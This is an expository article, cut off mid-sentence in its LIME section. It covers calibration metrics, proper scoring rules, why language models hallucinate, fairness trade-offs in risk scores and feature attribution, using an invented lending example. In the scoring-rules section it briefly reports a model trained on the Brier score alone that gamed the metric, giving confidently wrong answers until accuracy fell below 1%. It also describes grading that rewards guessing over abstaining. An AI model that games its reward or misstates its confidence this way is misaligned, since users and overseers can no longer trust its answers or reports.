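# Poor calibration and missing explanations as trust problems in deployed AI systems

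## What calibration, explanation and trust mean

Many AI systems attach a probability to their outputs, such as the probability that a borrower will default, that a scan shows a tumour, or that the answer to a question is correct. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the system is right. Explainability is the degree to which a person can reliably find out why the system produced a particular output. Engineers and regulators often treat both as conditions of trust in AI, because people who depend on a system can seldom check every output themselves.

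A bank might refuse a loan because its model rates the applicant "92% likely to default". The bank needs to know whether about 92 of every 100 applicants with that figure would fail to repay. The applicant needs to know the reason for the figure. It may be a low income, or it may be an old debt that the applicant has cleared but the credit file still lists, in which case the applicant could get the file corrected. The bank may well have good evidence that the figure is accurate but no explanation to give the applicant.

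### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, begin with the weather: on days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. In symbols, let p(x) be the probability that a model gives for case x, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is perfectly calibrated when, for every value v that it gives,

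$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,] = v.$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to right and wrong answers: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The loan model fits this description if "this applicant will default" is its answer and the probability is its confidence in that answer. Few predictions from a real model have exactly the same confidence, so Guo and colleagues sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct.

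Suppose the bank lends to 100 applicants whatever their score, and waits. (It has to lend to all of them, because an applicant whom it refuses never gets the chance to repay or default.) With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Model's probability of default | Applicants | Defaults | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 points |
| 50% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 10 points |
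| 92% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 27 points |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | |

When this bank's model predicts a 92% risk of default, only 65% of applicants actually default. The model is overconfident there because its confidence exceeds the actual frequency; an underconfident model errs the other way. Chance could easily explain the gap in the middle row, since 30 applicants with a true risk of 50% would produce 12 or fewer defaults about 18% of the time. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap at 92%, since a true risk that high would produce so few defaults less than once in a thousand times. Whether the error matters depends on the lending decision. A lender with good collateral who breaks even at a 70% risk would refuse these applicants if it trusted the model, but should lend to them at their actual risk of 65%.

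The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It averages the gaps between confidence and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{freq}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and N is the total. For the 100 loans this gives 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.27 = 0.084, so the model's figures are off by 8.4 percentage points on average. More than half of that comes from the 20 applicants in the top bin.

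The Brier score does without bins. It goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and it is the mean squared difference between each probability and its outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

An applicant with a predicted 92% chance of default adds (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064 to the sum if they default and 0.92² = 0.8464 if they repay. The three rows add 4.50, 7.50 and 6.01, giving a score of 18.01 / 100 = 0.180, where lower is better. Nearly a third of the total comes from the seven people who repaid despite a predicted 92% chance of default.

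Suppose a forecaster gives every applicant a 30% chance of default, which is the base rate (how common default is in the group). Because 30% of the applicants do default, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless for deciding whom to lend to. The forecaster lacks ranking ability, which means having higher confidence when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. The 30 defaulters and 70 repayers make 2,100 pairs. The bank's model puts 1,359 of them in the right order and ties on 532, so its AUROC is (1,359 + 266) / 2,100 = 0.77. The base-rate forecaster ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as chance.

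| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 0.084 | 0.77 | 0.180 |
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Bank's model, with 50% changed to 40% and 92% to 65% | 0 | 0.77 | 0.163 |

Real forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. For matches in Italy's top football league, *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) found that a base-rate forecast was almost perfectly calibrated but barely distinguished one match from another. The betting market and a statistical model had nearly equal calibration errors, but the market's forecasts were clearly better.

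In the last row of the table, the bank has corrected its figures after the fact. Calibration becomes perfect on these 100 loans, though the bank would have to check the new figures on fresh ones. Ranking ability does not change, because the correction keeps the applicants in the same order. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes more generally that calibration can be fixed, but no correction that preserves the order can add ranking ability that the model lacks.

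The Brier score responds to both properties, so it is a fair overall measure but a poor way to tell which one is at fault. The bank's 0.180 is the sum of 0.018 for miscalibration and 0.210 for the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus 0.048 for "resolution", the extent to which the bins differ in how often people default. Resolution can mislead when used alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), in which people judged whether cells were blasts (immature blood cells), notes that someone who is wrong about every cell with complete confidence gets the highest possible resolution. Only the miscalibration term penalizes those errors.

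This also applies to language models, with "this answer is correct" in place of "this applicant will default". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) computes AUROC this way, from confidence in correct and incorrect predictions. A language model's confidence can be taken from the probabilities it computes internally or from its stated confidence, which is the probability it gives in words or numbers when asked, and the two can differ.

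Even perfect calibration leaves the applicant's question unanswered. Calibration is a guarantee about groups, and Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients overall but miscalibrated for a small number with a certain medical history. They also point out that two forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day and both be calibrated, because each averages over a different set of days. So a bank could have two calibrated models that use different facts, one putting the applicant at 92% and the other at 30%. Choosing between them requires knowing which facts each model used.

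### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still draws on, defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the output. The review gives examples of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit. Accepting wrong outputs, as the crew did, is called over-reliance, and overruling correct ones, as a loan officer might, is called under-reliance.

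Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Operators who are sure of their own skill tend to keep manual control, and operators who trust a machine may have no time to switch it on. A loan officer with forty files to clear by evening may follow a model she distrusts, and the bank's logs will look the same as if she trusted it. The loan applicant bears the risk but has no output to accept or reject, so if he loses trust, it will show when he complains or goes to another lender.

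Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define it relative to a "contract", a specific thing that people trust the system to do, such as predicting defaults correctly or treating applicants of different races alike. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to make the system better or worse and see whether trust changes. Trust that comes from an attractive interface would stay the same even if the predictions got worse.

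People's perception of a system's accuracy can change even when its accuracy does not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had participants review the output of a simulated system that finds objects in images. Its accuracy was constant, but participants in every condition thought it was getting worse. Those who had to correct the boxes around the objects trusted it less than those who only marked outputs right or wrong. When the researchers repeated the design with a system that sorts texts by topic, also with constant accuracy, participants thought it was improving.

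Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, using a doctor to illustrate both. Trust is intrinsic when it rests on reasoning that looks sound, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice. It is extrinsic when it rests on a record, so a patient may trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses without following her reasoning. Intrinsic trust in a system requires a person to understand how it really reasons and to have some prior idea of what good reasoning on the matter would be, which a layperson often lacks. Extrinsic trust requires a person to believe that the test cases resemble the cases to come, and a hundred loans from a boom year provide little evidence about how a system will perform in a recession.

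A calibration table gives evidence about a model's record and an explanation gives evidence about its reasoning, but both can help users judge which outputs to trust. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does well on one kind of case and badly on another, a user can benefit from the model even though its accuracy has not changed. They note that calibrated probabilities can have the same effect. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means having some way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. With neither calibrated probabilities nor an explanation, the user has no basis for accepting some outputs and rejecting others.

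Lee and See name three bases of trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Better probabilities and explanations may do little for the third. An applicant can accept that a model is accurate, understand it well and still distrust the bank that owns it.

It follows that a loss of trust is sometimes what one should want. If a system cannot do what people would trust it to do, Jacovi and colleagues call warranted distrust "a desired outcome". The loan officer who learns to discount the 92% figure is using the invented model better than a colleague who takes it at its word. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for people who build AI products, likewise tells them that users should not trust such a system completely. The problem,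 then, is misplaced trust, whether too much or too little. (Lee and See call trust that matches a system's capability "calibrated", which is an analogy with the statistical term and a frequent source of confusion.)

### Explanations, and what they leave out

An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced an output. The US standards body NIST has tried to pin down what a good one requires. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles for it:

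- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Of the items in the list about explanation, knowledge limits is the one that also depends on calibration. Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier of bird species. Given a photograph of an apple, the classifier should report that it finds no bird. Given a blurred photograph of a bird, it should report that the image is too poor to name the species. The blurred bird calls for a confidence threshold, which is reliable only if the confidence scores are. If the invented bank set a 90% threshold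 for automatic refusal, it would refuse all 20 applicants in the top row, including the seven who would have repaid.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, because a system can make a correct decision and give a false account of why. NLP researchers more often call an accurate explanation faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces people. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and believes that it describes how the model reached the prediction.

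People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg point out, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need an explanation. An unfaithful explanation can also help people decide when to rely on a model, so better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed.

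Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. Six years later, there is no settled way to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls this an open validation problem because researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. The problem is more pressing for language models because they produce fluent explanations of their own answers on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current models favour plausibility, and that post-training on human feedback may work against faithfulness because it rewards the answers people prefer.

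The explainability gap is the difference between what a person needs to know about the reasons for an output and what the available explanations reliably convey. It depends on who is asking, and it can stay wide even when a lot of explanation is available. A developer looking for a bug can use pages of internal detail that would not help the applicant, who wants to know whether the bank has its facts right and what would have to change. Suppose the bank sends him a feature attribution, a list that gives each input a number for its share in the output, with "length of credit history" at the top. He can read the list but cannot tell whether it is faithful, and even a faithful list may not show whether the old debt is still on file.

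### The claim and the evidence for it

The claim at issue is that poor calibration and missing explanations lower people's trust in a system, and that fixing these faults helps people accept more of its right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones. Both parts sound like common sense, and writers on the subject often take them for granted. Phillips and colleagues, for example, write that "it can be assumed" that a system's failure to give its rationale affects how much users trust it.

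There is reason to doubt the claim that poor calibration and missing explanations lower trust. An overconfident system may well gain trust until users see its errors, and the Google PAIR guide warns that a misleadingly high confidence figure may lead people to accept a result blindly. A fluent but unfaithful explanation could have the same effect. In such cases, fixing the fault would lower trust, which would count against the claim about trust but support the claim about reliance. A study that measures only how much people trust a system cannot show whether a change fixed the fault or only made the screen more persuasive.

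No single kind of evidence covers the whole claim. Proofs establish what calibration guarantees and which desirable properties no system can combine, but they don't show how users respond. Measurements of models show how far confidence differs from accuracy on a given set of questions, and they go out of date as new models appear. Some tests of explanations use a model in which researchers have planted the reasons for its outputs, and check whether the explanation finds them. These tests measure faithfulness, but not whether people believe the explanation. Experiments on people can isolate how a confidence figure or an explanation affects reliance, though the participants usually lose little by a mistake. Surveys capture attitudes but miss behaviour. Bias audits compare a system's outputs or errors between groups of people, and can find a disparity without finding its cause. Records of systems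 in use have the real stakes that experiments lack, but in these cases bad probabilities and missing explanations tend to occur alongside wrong decisions, poor appeals and hostile press, so it is hard to tell which of them made users lose trust.

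## What mathematics shows about calibration

### Why decisions depend on calibration

A person who has to act on a probability should act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, and this rule sets a threshold. Suppose a loan earns G if the borrower repays and loses L if the borrower defaults, and the probability of default is p. The expected profit is (1 − p)G − pL, so lending pays when

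$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

The lender with good collateral, who breaks even at a 70% risk, might earn $7,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and lose $3,000 on a default, after selling the collateral. The invented model gives 20 applicants a 92% risk, at which a loan would lose $2,200 on average, so the lender refuses them all. Only 13 of them would default, so the overconfident score costs the lender the 7 × $7,000 − 13 × $3,000 = $10,000 it would have earned by lending to all 20.

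The model also gives 30 applicants a 50% risk when their actual risk is 40%. That error doesn't harm this lender, who lends at either figure. But a lender who earns $4,500 on a good loan and loses $5,500 on a bad one has a threshold of 45%, and would refuse all 30 and forgo 18 × $4,500 − 12 × $5,500 = $15,000. A calibration error changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the stated risk and the actual one, and the people who build a score seldom know every user's threshold.

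*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if no one who acts on them alone could gain by switching to a different action for everyone with a given prediction. The missed gain is called swap regret, which here is $10,000 for the first lender and $15,000 for the second. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Hu and Wu measure miscalibration as the largest swap regret that any decision could produce, with payoffs kept between 0 and 1.

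The words "on them alone" matter because other figures might support better decisions. The forecaster who gives everyone a 30% risk causes no swap regret. The lender with the 45% threshold would lend to all 100 applicants using that forecast and earn $150,000. With the bank's corrected figures, the same lender would refuse the riskiest 20 and earn $190,000.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

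A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is one. If a forecaster believes that the probability of default is q but reports p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q has an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p, so an honest report gives the best expected score. A forecaster who believes 65% and reports 92% raises the expected score from 0.228 to 0.300.

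Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected score would be q + (1 − 2q)p. For q = 0.65, this falls steadily from 0.65 at p = 0 to 0.35 at p = 1, so the forecaster would do best to report certainty.

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its true confidence in an answer, whether or not the answer is good. A language model that chooses both the answer and the confidence can therefore get a perfect Brier score by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and assigning them zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a very similar result. Training on the Brier score alone brought a model's score down to 0.005, which is almost perfect, but its accuracy fell from 31% to under 1%. With a reward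 equal to correctness minus the Brier score, accuracy rose to 66% and expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.07.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use a cruder rule, under which a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why hallucinations (plausible false statements) survive post-training. Of the ten influential benchmarks it examines, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth offered partial credit at most. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers, who choose models and training methods by such scores, end up selecting for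 guessing.

The remedy is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining costs none, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when p exceeds t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of ten questions. Answering them all earns 6 points on average with no penalty and 2 points with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3 it loses 6 points, and the model should abstain.

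A single penalty checks only whether confidence falls on the right side of one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this point about training, where a fixed penalty gives a model one fixed threshold. Averaging over all thresholds tests the whole scale, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and multiply the scores above by 1 − t, so that answering earns c − t. A model that answers whenever its stated confidence p exceeds t then earns, on average over thresholds from 0 to 1,

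$$\int_0^p (c-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,c-(p-c)^2\,\right].$$

Apart from the factor of one half, this is correctness minus the Brier score, the same reward that raised accuracy to 66%. So penalizing wrong answers and using proper scoring are two versions of the same idea.

In the published version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They tested the effect on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would welcome that trade, but it would lower GPT-5's score on a leaderboard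 that counts only right answers. When the questions stated a penalty of one point, the same technique raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models improved too.

The algebra proves that guessing maximizes the score, but it cannot prove that grading caused today's models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to answer, but does not separate them experimentally. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a more critical reply, argues that rewarding abstention fundamentally cannot work because a language model cannot detect when an answer lacks a factual basis.

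That last claim is too strong. A consistency check that asked GPT-5 to compare two of its own answers removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and a seventh of the right ones. If models had no means of telling right answers from wrong ones, those proportions would have been similar. But the signal is far from good enough. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its true probability of success.

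### Why a calibrated text predictor makes errors

Grading may explain why hallucinations persist, but they begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first made this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they showed that a calibrated model will produce false statements even if every statement in its training data is true.

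"Calibrated" has a special sense here. It concerns the probabilities with which a model produces whole texts, and has nothing to do with stated confidence. Roughly, if one collects all the texts that the model produces with a given probability, they should be that common, on average, in the source of its training data. (Gopalan and Hu count a meaningful and efficient definition of calibration for generated text among the open problems.)

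For example, suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the corpus concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. The share of items that appear only once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of any further birthday statements from the same source would concern birthdays that the corpus lacks. A model that imitates the source has to produce such statements about as often. But nothing in the corpus indicates which date is right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so the model will be wrong in about 20% of its birthday statements.

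The version with prompts and "I don't know" answers, which Kalai and colleagues prove, says that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here err is the model's error rate, s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays with s = 0.20, m = 364 and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.18 − δ. Over the set of texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the source. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, simply rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have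 made that improvement already.

The theorem assumes facts without any pattern, each with one correct answer drawn at random. Spelling and grammar have patterns that a model can learn, and the corpus repeats the capitals of countries many times, so the bound predicts no errors in these areas. Because it is only a lower bound, models can make more errors than it predicts. They are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though these usually appear in several places and the bound gives little reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of references.

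How much the theorem implies for deployed assistants is disputed. Kalai and colleagues apply the word "inevitable" only to models fresh from pretraining. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error. It would not imitate the source of its training data, so δ would be large, and the theorem would not apply. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. On this view, a good assistant should be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, though it can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. The theorem does not rule out an assistant that declines to guess birthdays and is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

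A system that always abstains makes no errors, but it also answers no questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) focuses on how many questions a system can answer without making an error.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that keeps answering freely cannot escape the theorem by being miscalibrated. Within the same framework, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will almost certainly produce some false ones, calibrated or not, and more training data alone will not fix this. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is roughly right for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get a sum right that no document contains. The theorems are therefore best read as results about arbitrary facts, for which a model has to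 look the answer up, abstain, or sometimes be wrong.

### Calibration against equal error rates

So far the results treat everyone as one population. Lenders and courts also have to treat different groups fairly, and there calibration conflicts with another natural standard. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a risk score. In the lending example they are:

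- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v default.
- **Balance for the positive class:** the people who default have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the people who repay have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate. The reason fits in a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its defaulters and y the average score of its repayers. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore

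$$\frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so the left side is also the same, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

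Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, such as refusing everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The result rests on an identity:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

- p is the group's base rate of default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who default.
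- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of repayers whom the score wrongly flags.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 100 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
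|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged (60% of them) | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone flagged (60% of them default) | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers flagged | 20 | 8 |
| All repayers | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A person who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B. The bank could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but it would then catch only 15% of that group's defaulters. Or it could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by flagging 32 repayers there instead of 8. Only 27% of the people flagged in group B would then default, and a loan officer who noticed would have good reason to take group B's flags less seriously.

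A score that is perfectly calibrated in both groups can still have a different PPV in each once the bank applies a cutoff. This happens, for example, if the flagged people in one group mostly score 90% and those in the other mostly 60%. Chouldechova says the PPVs must be equal, which holds if the flagged people have the same mix of scores in each group. The identity is always true, though, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not depend on this claim.

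Mathematics does not determine whether to give up calibration or equal error rates. Defenders of calibration can cite a hypothetical case from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017). A year in advance, a forecaster gives every day in one city an 80% chance of rain and every day in another a 20% chance. It then rains on 80% of days in the first city and 20% in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. She is right, but no one could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Unequal error rates therefore do not by themselves prove discrimination.

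Predicting loan defaults differs from predicting rain because a group's higher default rate may result from past discrimination, and refusing its members loans may keep the group poor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that corrective measures are sometimes appropriate, and Chouldechova argues that balancing error rates is desirable for some uses even at the expense of calibration. The choice between calibration and balanced error rates also affects who can reasonably trust the score. A loan officer wants a flag to indicate the same risk for every applicant, whereas an applicant who would repay wants the same chance of approval as people in other groups who would also repay. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, one of them will have a legitimate complaint. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was over the same conflict.

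### Calibration within many groups

Even calibration within two large groups is a weak guarantee. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender whose model gives every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying, equal to the community's average. The model is perfectly calibrated for that community, yet it treats the members who could easily repay no better than those who could not. Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. For each group S and each score v, it requires that

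$$\bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}[\,p^*_i \mid i \in S,\ x_i = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

where x_i is person i's score, p*_i is the actual probability of the outcome given everything in the data about that person, and α is the tolerance. The collection might contain every group that one can define by combining four facts from the application form. It need not mention race or sex.

Suppose 15 of the 30 applicants whose score the bank corrected to 40% have short credit histories, and 3 of these default, while 9 of the other 15 default. The score is calibrated for the 30 together but wrong for both halves, whose default rates are 20% and 60%. If "short credit history" were in its collection of groups, a multicalibrated model would have to give the two halves different scores. The lender with the 45% threshold could then lend to the applicants with short histories and refuse the others.

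The algorithm similarly starts with a rough set of scores, searches for a group and a score value where the predictions are off, shifts those predictions toward the observed frequency, and repeats until it finds no more violations. The process ends because each sufficiently large correction makes the scores more accurate overall. For the same reason, unlike equalizing error rates, enforcing multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. In the example, splitting the 30 applicants lowers their average Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20.

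The number of examples that the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra examples. Halving the tolerance, however, multiplies the number of examples required by about 45. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that in the worst case every method needs heavy computation when the collection of groups is very large.

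The guarantee also does not extend to individuals. It covers only groups above a minimum size, because calibration for every possible group would amount to perfect prediction, which no small sample can support. It takes the data as given, so if past discrimination lowered a community's wages, an accurate score will reflect those wages. It also covers only groups that a computation can identify from the data. The applicant mentioned earlier has a file that still lists a debt he has cleared. If nothing in the file distinguishes him from people who still owe the money, no group built from the file can separate him from them. His score could be multicalibrated and still far too high, and to have it corrected, he would first need to learn that the old debt had raised it.

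## How feature attribution works and what is proved about it

A feature attribution could in principle show the applicant how much the old debt raised his score. Several tools compute attributions, and they can give different results for the same score because they define an input's share of the score differently.

The invented bank's model is small enough to check by hand if its only inputs are whether the file lists an unpaid debt and whether the applicant's income is low. The following scores match the earlier table of 100 loans.

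| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debt on file | 92% (20 applicants) | 50% (30 applicants) |
| No unpaid debt on file | 10% (20 applicants) | 10% (30 applicants) |

The applicant whose file still lists a debt he has cleared has a low income and a score of 92%.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The best-known attribution tool, SHAP, is based on a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute different amounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the players and the gap between one output and the average output as the payoff. The bank's average score is 38.4%, so for this applicant there are 53.6 percentage points to divide among the inputs.

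A loan officer who knows nothing about an applicant should expect a score of 38.4%. If she first learns that the applicant's income is low, she should expect 51%, because half the applicants with low incomes score 92% and half score 10%. Learning of the debt then adds 41 points, which brings the score to 92%. If she learns of the debt first, it adds 28.4 points and the income then adds 25.2. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of the points it adds in the two orders.

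| Order | Points for low income | Points for unpaid debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 12.6 | 41.0 |
| Debt first | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| Average | 18.9 | 34.7 |

For n inputs, the share of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where N is the set of all inputs and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

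The shares always sum to the gap, here 18.9 + 34.7 = 53.6, because every order starts at the average and ends at the actual score. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values combine this property with two others. The first is that a missing input gets no share. The second is that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its share does not fall. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample. For a linear model with independent inputs, each share can be calculated directly by multiplying the input's weight by the difference between its value and its average.

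These numbers do not measure the effect of changing an input, though they are easily mistaken for it. The debt's share is 34.7 points, but deleting the debt from the file would cut the score by 82 points, from 92% to 10%. Another applicant has a low income and no unpaid debt. Her score is 10% whatever she earns, yet SHAP gives her low income a share of +6.3 points, because a low income raises the expected score when an applicant's debts are unknown.

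### LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals

LIME, which came out a year before SHAP, fits a simple model around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the weights of a few inputs. The fit minimizes

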